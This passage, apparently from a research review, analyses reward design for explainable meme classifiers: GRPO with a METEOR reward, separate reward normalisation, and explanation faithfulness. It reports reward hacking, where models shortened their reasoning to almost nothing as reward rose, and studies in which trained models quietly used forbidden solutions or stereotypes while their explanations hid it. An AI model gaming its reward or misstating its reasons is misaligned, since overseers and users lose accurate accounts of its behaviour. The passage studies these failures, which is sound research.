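The runs without SFT isolate the effect of reinforcement learning better, because the model never saw a reference explanation and could learn about the references only through its rewards. On Hateful Memes, METEOR still rose from about 0.20 to 0.47, nearly as high as after basic SFT. The small weight on METEOR therefore did not prevent a large change in the explanations, though learning the format and the target length probably contributed.

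In that run BERTScore reached only 0.73, compared with 0.77 after basic SFT. The explanations had almost the same word overlap with the references but were less similar to them by BERTScore, which METEOR training did not target. This gap is larger than the 0.01 fall in the run after basic SFT and less likely to be due to rounding, but it doesn't show that readers would like the explanations less.

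On ArMeme, the run without SFT had a low macro-F1 but reached a METEOR score of 0.421, only 0.02 below the best system. The average METEOR score barely reflected the run's failure on the rarer classes, partly because most test memes belong to the largest class.

#### Reused results

Four of the five GRPO runs on Hateful Memes may have used a METEOR weight below 0.12. All the Hateful Memes results in the table for SFT and for GRPO without the thinking-length reward are identical to those in the earlier paper on MemeReason. Separate training runs would be unlikely to match exactly, so Kmainasi and colleagues probably reused the results. If so, those four GRPO runs, including the one in which BERTScore fell, had a METEOR weight of 0.05 and a KL coefficient of 0.04.

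This would also affect the comparison in the last two rows. The thinking-length reward would have been added along with other changes, including a METEOR weight more than twice as high, so the rise in macro-F1 from 0.79 to 0.80 could not be attributed to that reward alone. The higher weight did not visibly raise METEOR, which was 0.52 in both runs.

### What raised METEOR

One printed ArMeme example shows how little METEOR can depend on the label. In the top panel, someone wearing an American flag on their head tells their father they are coming. In the bottom panel, a man in traditional clothes wishes his son a safe journey. The gold label is propaganda because the meme plays on cultural identity and family feeling.

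The GRPO-trained model wrongly answered "not propaganda", but 37 of the 64 words in its explanation exactly match words in the 73-word reference. After a later training stage, it gave the correct label, and 42 of the 70 words in its explanation match. Under the 2005 formula, before the penalty for scattered matches, the first explanation scores 0.51 and the second 0.58. Most of the matches come from describing the panels and quoting the captions, which both explanations and the reference do. The argument for a label makes up only a small part of each text.

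Some references also name the gold label. The one for this meme calls it propaganda, and another ends by mentioning the "not-propaganda" classification, but the one printed for a hateful meme doesn't name its label. When the reference does name it, METEOR gives a little credit for matching label words, on top of the label reward. In this example, one extra match adds 0.014 to the METEOR score before the penalty, and so less than 0.002 to the total reward. An explanation of the wrong label may get this credit too, because "propaganda" will match the second half of "not-propaganda" if the software splits words at hyphens.

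More accurate labels can't account for much of the rise in METEOR. GRPO after reasoning SFT raised accuracy on Hateful Memes from 79.2% to 81.2%, and the reported rise in METEOR was 0.02. Correct explanations score 0.07 higher than wrong ones here, so two more correct labels in every hundred would raise the average METEOR score by about 0.001. Even a difference of 0.3 would raise it by only 0.006.

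Longer explanations could be that source. Suppose an 87-word explanation matches 45 words of an 87-word reference. Adding 13 words, three of which match, raises the score from 0.52 to 0.54 before the penalty. The explanation-length reward encourages this change, so it could raise METEOR even if METEOR had no weight in the total reward.

The two printed examples that compare a model before and after GRPO suggest that training did not lead to padding or strings of stock words. Neither appears in the explanations, which became shorter, going from about 83 words to about 70 in one example and 74 in the other. But these are only two examples, and they were chosen to show improved labels.

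GRPO may also have reduced the number of outputs with no readable explanation. If 2% of outputs had scored zero for that reason and the rest averaged 0.5, fixing them would raise the average by 0.01. The remaining possibility is that the METEOR reward led the model to use more of GPT-4o's usual phrasing. That is consistent with the score rising without visible padding, but the published results are not enough to distinguish it from the other causes.

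### Shorter reasoning

Kmainasi and colleagues observed what they call reward hacking. During GRPO on ArMeme, the reward rose while the outputs got steadily shorter, because the model was cutting its reasoning, in some cases to almost nothing. SFT on reasoning traces slowed this decline but did not stop it. The researchers had seen a similar drop in output length on Hateful Memes with MemeReason, in the run that began with reasoning SFT.

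MemeReason's reward had no term for the length or content of the reasoning. Apart from keeping the expected structure, a model could write as little as it liked before its label without losing any reward directly. The thinking-length reward closed this gap. With $L$ as the length of the reasoning,

$$R_{\text{think}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } L \ge 150 \\ \exp\left(-\dfrac{(L-150)^2}{2 \times 50^2}\right) & \text{if } L < 150. \end{cases}$$

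The length reward is 0.61 at a length of 100, 0.14 at 50 and 0.01 for an empty trace. After weighting, a model that leaves out the reasoning loses almost 0.10, more than a quarter of the reward for a correct label. The length reward doesn't increase beyond 150, so the formula doesn't encourage ever longer reasoning. With this term in place, the length of the reasoning stabilised. But the term checks only length, so a model could satisfy it with filler.

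Whether the shortening was harmful depends on what the reasoning is for. If its only purpose is to reach the correct label, the evidence of harm is weak, since macro-F1 on ArMeme rose from 0.54 to 0.577 in the run that began with reasoning SFT and had no minimum length. Adding the minimum raised macro-F1 to 0.597, while accuracy fell from 72.9% to 72.6%. If moderators or developers wanted to read the reasoning, shortening it was a loss that the original reward did not penalize.

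None of this shows that the model hacked METEOR. METEOR scores only the explanation, which comes after the reasoning and the label, so shorter reasoning doesn't change the score. A much shorter explanation would have lowered METEOR by reducing recall, and would also have lost explanation-length reward. If the model had hacked METEOR, its explanations would match more of the reference without being more useful to readers. The small fall in BERTScore in one run is consistent with that, but is far too little evidence to establish it.

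### Missing comparisons

The most useful missing experiment is a supervised GRPO run with the METEOR weight set to zero and everything else unchanged. Without it, one can't tell what effect, if any, the METEOR reward had on the explanations or the labels.

Kmainasi and colleagues dropped METEOR from the reward in a later training stage. They trained the best supervised model further on 2,000 unlabelled memes from each domain, treating the majority label among its 16 outputs for each meme as correct. METEOR scores went from 0.52 to 0.51 on Hateful Memes and from 0.441 to 0.442 on ArMeme, so the explanations stayed about as similar to the references without that reward. But the model had already been trained with METEOR, and this stage used a fifth of the earlier learning rate, so the result can't show how similar the explanations would have been without METEOR from the start.

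METEOR is also both a reward and a test score in these experiments. The test memes are new to the model, so a higher score does mean that it learned something general. It could have learned either a better way of explaining memes or GPT-4o's habits of phrasing, which carry over to new memes just as easily. BERTScore is only a partial check because it uses the same GPT-4o references. Kmainasi and colleagues acknowledge that both scores measure similarity to a reference and don't directly measure faithful reasoning, and the paper on MemeReason says that automatic metrics only partly reflect human judgement.

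Human ratings of the trained models' explanations would be a better test, but neither paper reports any. People evaluated only training and reference materials. They rated the reference explanations and the reasoning traces used for SFT, and labelled about 150 ArMeme memes to check the propaganda techniques that other language models had assigned. Kmainasi's (2026) thesis on this line of work, *Enhancing Multimodal Meme Content Moderation with Reinforcement Learning*, may contain further evaluations, but it is under embargo until July 2028.

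#### ProKDA's comparison

*Learn Before You Judge*, a later paper from an independent group, uses MemeReason as a baseline for its own method, ProKDA, which trains a model in three stages. The model first learns background knowledge about memes, which GPT-4o wrote with the help of Wikipedia. It then learns to output only the label. Finally, it learns to prefer the correct label to the wrong one on memes where it was unsure.

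The comparison covers only MemeReason's labels. MemeReason's accuracy of 81.2% and macro-F1 of 79.0 (out of 100) match the figures published by Kmainasi and colleagues, and *Learn Before You Judge* takes most of its baseline results from the original papers. ProKDA reaches 83.5% accuracy with a seven-billion-parameter model, but the 2.3-point difference doesn't show which system labels memes better, because they were tested on different sets. ProKDA's test set has 1,000 memes, half of them hateful, while MemeReason's has 2,000, of which 37.5% are hateful.

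Three master's students rated explanations the model wrote before training, after the first stage and after all three stages. They did not rate MemeReason's explanations, so those still have no independent human evaluation.

ProKDA's ratings show why a run without METEOR is needed. On a five-point scale, average informativeness rose from 2.35 to 3.74 after the first stage and to 3.94 after the last, and persuasiveness rose from 2.39 to 3.82 and then to 4.06. The second and third stages trained the model only on labels. If the later gains are real, explanations can improve without an explanation reward, so better explanations after GRPO would not by themselves show that METEOR helped. But with three raters and later gains of about 0.2 points, the improvement could be small or due to chance.

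*Learn Before You Judge* also argues that learning to explain and label at the same time makes the labels worse. On Hateful Memes, the same seven-billion-parameter model reached 72.0% accuracy after SFT on explanations followed by labels, and 75.6% after SFT on labels alone. A three-billion-parameter model reached 67.0% and 72.2%.

Kmainasi and colleagues' results are mixed on whether producing explanations hurts classification. On Hateful Memes, their best explaining model had a higher macro-F1 than a similar model trained only to classify (0.80 against 0.77). On ArMeme, the two were almost equal in macro-F1 (0.597 against 0.594), but the classifier was more accurate (76.6% against 72.6%). The explaining model was also trained on detailed labels and reasoning traces, so neither comparison isolates the effect of producing explanations.

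The SFT results in *Learn Before You Judge* may not carry over to a METEOR reward. Its models write the explanation before the label, so a poor explanation can lead to a wrong label, whereas Kmainasi and colleagues' models give the label first. During training, however, their label and explanation still share one total reward.

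## How the label and explanation rewards interact in GRPO

When a composite reward puts a weight of 0.35 on the label and 0.12 on METEOR, GRPO does not keep the label about three times as important. Because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, METEOR's influence depends on whether the sampled outputs agree on the label. METEOR hardly matters when they disagree, but it can determine the whole update when they agree, however small its weight.

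### Four outputs for one meme

The two weights come from Kmainasi and colleagues' meme system. Suppose the model writes four outputs for one meme, with METEOR scores of 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, and all four earn the same format and length rewards. These rewards cancel when GRPO subtracts the group mean, so the totals below omit them. In the mixed group, only the outputs scoring 0.45 and 0.60 on METEOR have the right label.

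| METEOR | All labels right: total | Advantage | Mixed group: label | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.404 | −1.34 | right | 0.404 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.410 | −0.45 | wrong | 0.060 | −1.02 |
| 0.55 | 0.416 | 0.45 | wrong | 0.066 | −0.98 |
| 0.60 | 0.422 | 1.34 | right | 0.422 | 1.05 |

When all the labels are right, the total rewards differ only because of their METEOR scores. The weight of 0.12 multiplies both the differences between outputs and their standard deviation, so it cancels when GRPO divides one by the other. A weight of 0.05 or 0.001 would give the same four advantages.

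In the mixed group, nearly all the variation comes from the labels. The two outputs with correct labels have advantages only 0.10 apart, compared with 2.68 when every label is correct.

If all four labels are wrong, every total falls by 0.35 and the advantages are the same as when all four are right. The reference explanation justifies the gold label, so training reinforces the output whose explanation sounds most like a justification of that label, even though the output gives a wrong one. In basic GRPO, the tokens of the wrong label receive the same positive advantage as the explanation. With only two classes, all four outputs share the same wrong label, and the effects on it largely cancel because the advantages sum to zero. ArMeme has four classes, so the outputs can give different wrong labels, and differences in METEOR score can reinforce one wrong label over another.

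The switch between these two regimes is abrupt. In a group of 16 outputs, a METEOR score one standard deviation higher adds only 0.08 to the advantage if one label is wrong, but 1 if all the labels are right. In this example, the METEOR scores have the same spread as above and are unrelated to whether the label is right.

In a real run, the other rewards also vary. For explanations of 70, 80, 90 and 100 words, the weighted explanation-length reward would have a standard deviation of 0.021, about three times METEOR's 0.0067. The weights still set the balance among the rewards that vary within a group, and METEOR alone determines the advantages only when no other reward varies.

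### More agreement as training succeeds

The label reward makes correct labels more likely, so successful training produces more groups in which every label is correct. If the model labels a given meme correctly 90% of the time, 16 independent samples are all correct in 19% of groups. At 99%, they are all correct in 85% of groups. Training can therefore shift from mainly rewarding label accuracy to mainly rewarding METEOR and length, even if the reward weights stay the same.

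To tell how far this has gone, developers would have to record the share of unanimous groups during training, because that share can vary widely at the same average accuracy. A model with 80% accuracy might get each meme right in 80% of samples, and then only 3% of groups would be entirely correct. But if it got four-fifths of the memes right every time and the rest wrong every time, every group would be unanimous.

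A growing share of unanimous groups may be one reason METEOR rose so much in the Hateful Memes run without SFT, despite its small weight.

### Normalising each reward separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, start from a related problem. Suppose a model writes two outputs and can earn two rewards of 1 each. GRPO gives the same advantages, −0.71 and 0.71, whether the better output earns one reward and the other none, or the better output earns both and the other none. Their remedy, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

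$$A_j = w_{\text{label}}\,\frac{r_{\text{label},j} - \mathrm{mean}(r_{\text{label}})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{\text{label}})} + w_{\text{METEOR}}\,\frac{r_{\text{METEOR},j} - \mathrm{mean}(r_{\text{METEOR}})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{\text{METEOR}})}$$

GDPO then normalises these sums across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. A reward that is the same for all four meme outputs contributes zero. Before the batch normalisation, the four outputs get the following values.

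| METEOR | All labels right | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | −0.16 | 0.19 (right) |
| 0.50 | −0.05 | −0.40 (wrong) |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.30 (wrong) |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.51 (right) |

In the mixed group, METEOR's influence relative to the label is about nine times as large as under GRPO. The two outputs with right labels are now 0.32 apart, and the average gap between right and wrong labels is 0.70, compared with 0.10 and 2.00 under GRPO. When all the labels are right, METEOR keeps its low weight, and the values are at most 0.16 in either direction instead of 1.34.

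The batch normalisation partly undoes this because it divides by the standard deviation across the batch, which shrinks as mixed groups become rarer. The next table assumes that METEOR has the same spread in every group and is unrelated to whether the label is right.

| Share of groups with unanimous labels | Final advantage of the 0.60 output when all labels are right |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
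| 90% | 0.99 |
| 100% | 1.34 |

GDPO therefore limits METEOR's influence in unanimous groups only while the batch still contains many mixed groups. If every group is unanimous, METEOR's weight cancels again.

A low METEOR score can also outweigh a right label more easily under GDPO. In a group with 15 right labels out of 16, a correctly labelled output gets a negative value if its METEOR score is more than 0.75 standard deviations below the mean. Under GRPO, the score would have to be more than 3.3 standard deviations below. All these figures for the meme weights are calculated from the formulas, not measured in training runs.

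#### Results on tools, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tasks whose answers a program can check, and none of their rewards scored an explanation. In the tool-calling task, a model had to call the right software functions in a required format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Training | Accuracy, 1.5B model | Correct format, 1.5B | Accuracy, 3B model | Correct format, 3B |
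|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.9% | 4.7% | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Skipping the division by the standard deviation would keep METEOR's weight low in every group. This would suit a developer who wants METEOR to matter little, but it may leave the reward too small to improve explanations. In the tool-calling task, the model trained without the division never learned the format. One possible reason is that the format reward has a much smaller range than the correctness reward. The division scales the format reward up in groups where correctness does not vary, and without it the format reward stays small.

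In the mathematics experiments, three models received one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Models trained with GDPO exceeded the length limit less often than those trained with GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. They were more accurate in ten combinations, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. The largest accuracy gain over GRPO was on AIME, a set of competition problems, where the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. That model had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO's advantage was mostly that it avoided the drop in accuracy that GRPO caused.

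On coding tasks with rewards for passing tests and staying within a length limit, models trained with GDPO had test pass rates 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than those trained with GRPO. When a third reward was added for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about equal, but the GDPO models' programs had fewer errors and exceeded the length limit less often.

### When one reward dominates another

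Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of the order of normalisation in *Two is better than one*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics without answer keys, using two rewards with a weight of 0.5 each. One reward measured how many of the sampled outputs reached the same final answer, and the other measured how confidently the model predicted its own tokens. They compared adding the rewards before normalising with normalising them separately.

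When the rewards were added together before being normalised, the confidence reward varied more and dominated training. Its gradient (the signal that changes the model's weights) was 10 to 20 times larger than the gradient for agreement. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at 69.4% and fell to 46.5% by step 280. When each reward was normalised separately, accuracy peaked at 73.0% and was still 67.2% at step 280. Each result comes from a single run, but a gap of more than 20 points is less likely to be due to chance than the small differences in the meme experiments.

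In the mixed group of meme outputs, the label reward dominates by a similar mechanism, with a weighted standard deviation 26 times METEOR's. This is less worrying than the case of Joarder and colleagues, where a model could raise the dominant reward by repeating a confident but empty template. On memes, METEOR dominates only once the labels agree.

Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, studied a task closer to meme classification. Their model classified photos by the exact type of aircraft, flower or car, with one reward for the format and one for the right class. The format reward quickly approached its maximum, and they argue that it then dominated the total reward and diluted the accuracy reward. Normalising the two rewards separately raised accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points.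 They fixed the random seeds, so these results do not show how much accuracy would vary between repeated runs.

Zhu and colleagues' explanation does not quite fit GRPO's formula. If every output in a group earns the full format reward, that reward cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean, so it cannot dilute the accuracy reward. It can compete with accuracy when some outputs fail the format, either early in training or occasionally later. The improvement could therefore be real even if saturation is not its cause. But it concerns labels, and they did not reward the quality of the reasoning.

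*BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) uses three rewards to score image captions on whether their claims are correct, how much of a reference caption they cover, and how well they read. Like METEOR, each reward can take many values between its minimum and maximum. Ye and colleagues prove that when GRPO adds the rewards before normalising, two outputs with the same total always get the same advantage, even if their strengths differ. For example, a fluent caption that misses half the reference can get the same advantage as a clumsy one that covers it all. They report that normalising each reward separately produced better captions than GRPO did.

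With the meme weights, this kind of tie cannot hide a wrong label, because if the other rewards are equal, a perfect METEOR score adds only 0.12, while a right label adds 0.35. GDPO also keeps every right label above every wrong one in groups of 16. Reversing that order would take a METEOR gap of more than 5.8 standard deviations, and two values in a group of 16 can differ by at most 5.7.

### Four ways to limit METEOR

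A developer who wants to keep METEOR in the reward can lower its weight, add it only when the label is right, cap it, or normalise it separately. The table shows the calculated gap between the advantages of the outputs with METEOR scores of 0.45 and 0.60 under each option. The row for separate normalisation assumes that half the groups in the batch are mixed.

| Reward design | All labels right | Mixed group | All labels wrong |
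|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2.68 | 0.10 | 2.68 |
| METEOR weight cut from 0.12 to 0.012 | 2.68 | 0.01 | 2.68 |
| METEOR paid only for a right label | 2.68 | 0.09 | 0 |
| METEOR capped at 0.50 | 2.31 | 0.03 | 2.31 |
| Separate normalisation | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 |

#### A smaller weight

Lowering METEOR's weight reduces its influence where that influence was already small. It also reduces METEOR's influence relative to the length or format reward when either varies within the group. If only METEOR varies, lowering the weight has no effect until it reaches zero.

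Liu and colleagues measured something similar with their length reward, keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The share of AIME answers over the length limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25. Their explanation is that staying short is much easier than solving a competition problem, so the model learns it first almost regardless of the weight. The cancelling of weights in GRPO may contribute, but it cannot fully explain the result, because GDPO was also insensitive to the weight.

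#### Paying only for a right label

Liu and colleagues recommend making the easier reward conditional on the harder one when rewards differ in difficulty. In their test, a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. With GDPO, this change raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, AIME accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but accuracy fell slightly on three of the other four benchmarks. Changing the weight of the length reward also had more predictable effects once the reward was conditional.

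Applied to memes, this rule would give the METEOR reward only when the label is right, so a response with the wrong label would earn nothing for resembling the gold explanation. It would not change the rewards in groups where every label is right, and these groups become more common as training succeeds. A model can fully satisfy a length limit, after which that reward stops varying, but explanations almost never match the reference exactly. METEOR scores therefore nearly always differ within a group, and GRPO scales up those differences.

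Under this rule, the two wrong outputs in the mixed group would get a METEOR reward of zero, which would greatly increase the spread of that reward. With separate normalisation, the gap between the two right outputs would then shrink from 0.32 to 0.07 before batch normalisation. METEOR would act mostly as a second label reward and do little to distinguish between explanations.

A reward can also be conditional on length. Ye and colleagues give their reward for good writing only if the caption's length is within a set range relative to the reference. A developer could use the same condition for METEOR to discourage padding, although a model could still fill the permitted length with stock words.

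#### A cap

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023) provides direct evidence for limiting METEOR. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of a conversation. With METEOR as the only reward and no KL penalty, an evaluation score rose and then fell as METEOR kept rising. The average over five seeds turned downwards between METEOR scores of about 0.18 and 0.23. The evaluation score was an average of other automatic metrics of wording and diversity, so the study does not show at what METEOR score people would have started to prefer text from earlier in training.

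Moskovitz and colleagues also trained models on a reward for matching the intent of the reference line, such as asking a question. They fitted a surface to the evaluation scores from both sets of runs, and it peaked at different METEOR and intent values from those found for each reward alone. A cap chosen in a METEOR-only run may therefore be wrong once a label reward is added. Early stopping has a similar problem, because the two rewards can stop being useful at different times.

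They adjust the weights during training so that each reward's average reaches its target without going far past it. In one version, a reward's weight can drop to zero once the target is met, but its score may still rise as the model improves on other rewards. Another version keeps adjusting the weight to hold the score at the target. They report that this kind of limit improved evaluation scores.

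A simpler cap replaces every METEOR score above 0.50 with 0.50. Once all the explanations in a group reach the cap, METEOR has no further effect. Until then, GRPO magnifies small shortfalls. In the group with four right labels, only the explanation scoring 0.45 is below the cap, and its advantage is −1.73. The cap also doesn't change scores below 0.50, so a good explanation that scores low because it uses unusual words still gets a smaller reward than one that reaches the cap by copying common phrases. To choose the cap well, a developer would need readers' ratings of explanations at different METEOR scores.

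#### Separate normalisation

In mixed groups, GDPO's separate normalisation lets the developer choose how much one standard deviation of METEOR counts relative to one of label correctness, regardless of the spread of the raw scores. But it also scales up small differences in METEOR. If these are mostly noise in wording, that noise would have more influence in mixed groups, where the label reward previously outweighed it.

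Balancing the rewards does not prevent reward hacking either. Joarder and colleagues also had to penalise the small share of tokens most responsible for making their model's output less varied. Without that penalty, the model trained with separately normalised rewards kept working longer than models trained on either reward alone, but its accuracy on GSM8K still fell from 56.6% at step 240 to 1.1% at step 260.

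## Explanations that score well but misstate the model's reasons

Neither the label reward nor METEOR depends on why the model chose its label, however a developer balances the two. METEOR only compares the explanation with a reference that justifies the gold label. Suppose the forum's model labels the tomato post "advert" only because it ends with an exclamation mark. If the model copies the reference explanation, about praise for a product and a discount, it scores almost 1 on METEOR. An accurate explanation, "The post ends with an exclamation mark, and such posts are usually adverts", scores about 0.13 under the 2005 formula, because it shares only "the", "post" and "and" with the reference.

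METEOR compares an explanation only with a reference text, so an explanation can get a perfect score and still misstate the model's reasons. This doesn't show how often models trained with METEOR do so. If a model relies on the same evidence as the reference's writer, an explanation close to the reference will be faithful. But METEOR would give the same text the same score if the model had relied on something else. The other rewards in the composite that Kmainasi and colleagues used for memes can't distinguish these cases either, because they depend only on the output and the gold label.

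Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pointed out a related problem with BLEU in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. If the gold label is A and the model predicts B, an explanation supporting A will get a higher BLEU score than one supporting B.

### Using forbidden information

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, measured how optimisation affects faithfulness when the reward depends only on the text. They used learned reward models instead of METEOR, and two tasks in which the prompt contains useful information that the model must not use:

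- In **Math Book**, the model answers a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt includes some solved problems, one of which is the problem itself, and an instruction not to use the solutions.
- In **BiasQA**, the model chooses a male or female pronoun to complete a sentence about, for example, a client and a toolmaker. The instruction is not to rely on stereotypes about who does which job.

In both tasks, the model writes a chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning) before its answer, and this serves as the explanation.

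To see what a reward model would favour, Ferreira and colleagues had a large language model write three responses to each of 200 Math Book problems: a wrong answer, a right answer that admitted using the solutions, and a right answer that did not admit it. When the prompt forbade using the solutions, the reward model scored right answers above wrong ones but gave lower scores to those with an admission, because it could detect a violation only if the response admitted it. When the prompt did not forbid using the solutions, right answers scored highly with or without an admission.

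To identify when a model had used the forbidden information, the researchers then ran each prompt again without it, replacing the solution with a solution to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the answer was correct (or, in BiasQA, stereotypical) only when the information was present, and the explanation contained no admission that the model had used it. A language model judged whether there was an admission, and agreed with the researchers 95% of the time on Math Book and 79% on BiasQA.

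### Rates before and after optimisation

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, already trained to follow instructions, and two reward models with 8 and 27 billion parameters. For each prompt, Ferreira and colleagues sampled ten responses and picked those with the highest and lowest rewards. They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better response of a pair more likely and the worse one less likely. Unlike GRPO, DPO doesn't score new samples during training.

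The table gives the percentage of unfaithful explanations, averaged over three runs. The "single" columns use one response per prompt, generated by always choosing the most probable next token. The "majority" columns use the majority result of 16 sampled responses. The rows with a warning show results for the remedy described below.

| Training | Math Book, single | Math Book, majority | BiasQA, single | BiasQA, majority |
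|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| 8B reward model | 25.7 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| 8B, broad warning | 24.5 | 33.6 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| 8B, narrow warning | 22.8 | 31.6 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| 27B reward model | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| 27B, broad warning | 28.3 | 35.2 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| 27B, narrow warning | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

Training with the 27B reward model raised the rate in all four columns, while training with the 8B reward model raised it on Math Book but lowered it on BiasQA. The increase on Math Book was larger for a smaller Llama model with three billion parameters, whose majority rate rose from 21.1% to 39.9% with either reward model.

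The accuracy figures are more direct evidence of hidden cheating. After DPO with the 27B reward model, single-response accuracy on Math Book rose from 74.8% to 81.6% when the solution was in the prompt, but only from 56.7% to 57.7% when it was not. Most of the improvement therefore depended on a solution the model was not supposed to use. Only 4.3% of the trained model's explanations mentioned that it had used the solution.

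The unfaithfulness rates include some chance results. Before training, the BiasQA rate was 13.7%, yet mentioning the profession raised the share of stereotypical answers by only 4.8 percentage points. At least about 9% of answers must therefore have moved away from the stereotype when the profession was present. Some answers probably flip in either direction after any small change of wording. But DPO with the 27B reward model increased the profession's effect from 4.8 to 17.6 points, which is hard to explain by random flips.

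Ferreira and colleagues also tried best-of-N, a method without training that samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. On Math Book, its results are weaker evidence of cheating. Choosing the best of 16 raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6% with the solution in the prompt, but also from 56.4% to 78.6% without it. They report that the share of unfaithful explanations rose with N, but they compared the best response with a random response to the altered prompt, so the share would have risen even if the model had relied on the solution no more than before. On BiasQA, they made the comparison fairer by choosing the best of 16 in both conditions, and the effect of the profession grew from 7.6 points to 20.9.

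### Telling the reward model what affected the answer

As a remedy, Ferreira and colleagues gave the reward model information about what had caused the answer (a causal attribution). If removing the forbidden information changed the answer, they added a warning to the response before scoring it. On Math Book, the warning was "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." In the broad version, any change of answer triggered the warning. In the narrow version, the answer had to change from the correct or stereotypical one to a different one.

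The warnings lowered the rate of unfaithful explanations in 14 of the table's 16 comparisons with the same reward model. On BiasQA, every rate ended below its level before DPO. On Math Book, the majority rates stayed above their pre-DPO level, so the warnings only partly offset the effect of training. Adding the warning to every response in a best-of-N test had little effect, which suggests the wording alone does not explain the improvement.

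This remedy mainly teaches a model to avoid the forbidden information, and much less to be honest about using it. Responses get the warning whether or not they admit using the information, so admitting it brings no advantage. The narrow warning also relies on almost the same test that later measures unfaithfulness, so it may look more effective than it would under a different test.

A larger obstacle for explanation models is that someone has to know which feature to remove. The feature is easy to identify when the prompt contains the solution to a problem, but a meme classifier might rely on a font, a watermark or a particular face that its developers don't suspect.

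### How closely METEOR resembles this case

Like the ordinary reward models in these experiments, METEOR has the weakness of scoring the text without information about what led to the answer. But the rates in the table don't apply to METEOR, because the reward models gave admissions lower scores for conflicting with an instruction, whereas METEOR treats the words of an admission like any others.

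METEOR could still slightly discourage a model from admitting what it relied on, because references seldom contain such admissions. Suppose an explanation copies the 21-word tomato reference and adds "I mainly relied on the exclamation mark at the end." The ten extra words match nothing in the reference, so the score falls from 1.00 to 0.95. METEOR has a weight of 0.12 in the meme experiments, so the admission lowers the total reward by about 0.005. GRPO can magnify this small difference when all the responses in a group give the same label. These figures are calculated from the formulas, and training could discourage such admissions only if the model sampled them.

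Whether a model writes its explanation before or after its answer also matters. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. The models in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments reason before they answer, so they may need at least some of that reasoning. The meme models write their explanation after the label, so it can't help them choose the label.

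### Testing faithfulness by changing the input

A developer can test an explanation by changing a feature of the input and checking whether the label and the explanation change together. For example, they could delete the exclamation mark from the tomato post. If the label changed to "not advert" and the original explanation had not mentioned punctuation, that explanation left out a feature that affected the label. If the label stayed the same, the model might still be relying on another feature that the developer didn't think to change.

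Researchers often add a feature instead, in the form of a hint. *CRoS* (2026) starts with questions that a model answers correctly, then adds a hint that suggests a wrong answer. The score is the share of switches to that answer in which the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. Because the questions are open-ended, the model is unlikely to arrive at the suggested answer by chance.

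*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. The six kinds of hint included a professor's opinion and an answer key obtained without permission. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and a judge model found that their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was 79.4% when the hint came from the answer key, but 35.5% when the hint was a statement that the model had given the same answer before.

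These percentages depend heavily on the method. A different way of classifying the same responses gave an overall rate of 82.6%. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 39% in an earlier study by Chen and colleagues. Young thinks more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference.

In a rougher count based on keywords, acknowledgements of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are the text users read. Young suggests that models suppress this information. But the prompt asked them to select one answer, so some final answers may have been too short to mention the hint. The gap is relevant to the meme models because METEOR scores only the explanation shown to users, so a reasoning trace that named the real influence would not affect the score.

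### Testing whether explanations predict behaviour

A model is simulatable if an observer can predict its outputs, and a faithful explanation should make those predictions easier. Someone who reads that the tomato post is an advert because it offers a discount would expect a different label if the discount were removed. That prediction will be wrong if the model relies on the exclamation mark instead.

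When the observer has to predict the label that the explanation accompanies, the explanation may simply give it away. Hase and colleagues introduced leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) to deal with this. Their observer, usually another language model, predicts the label from the input alone and then from the input and the explanation together. An explanation scores 1 if it turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference. The observer also predicts the label from the explanation alone. If that prediction is right, the explanation counts as leaking the label. The final score is

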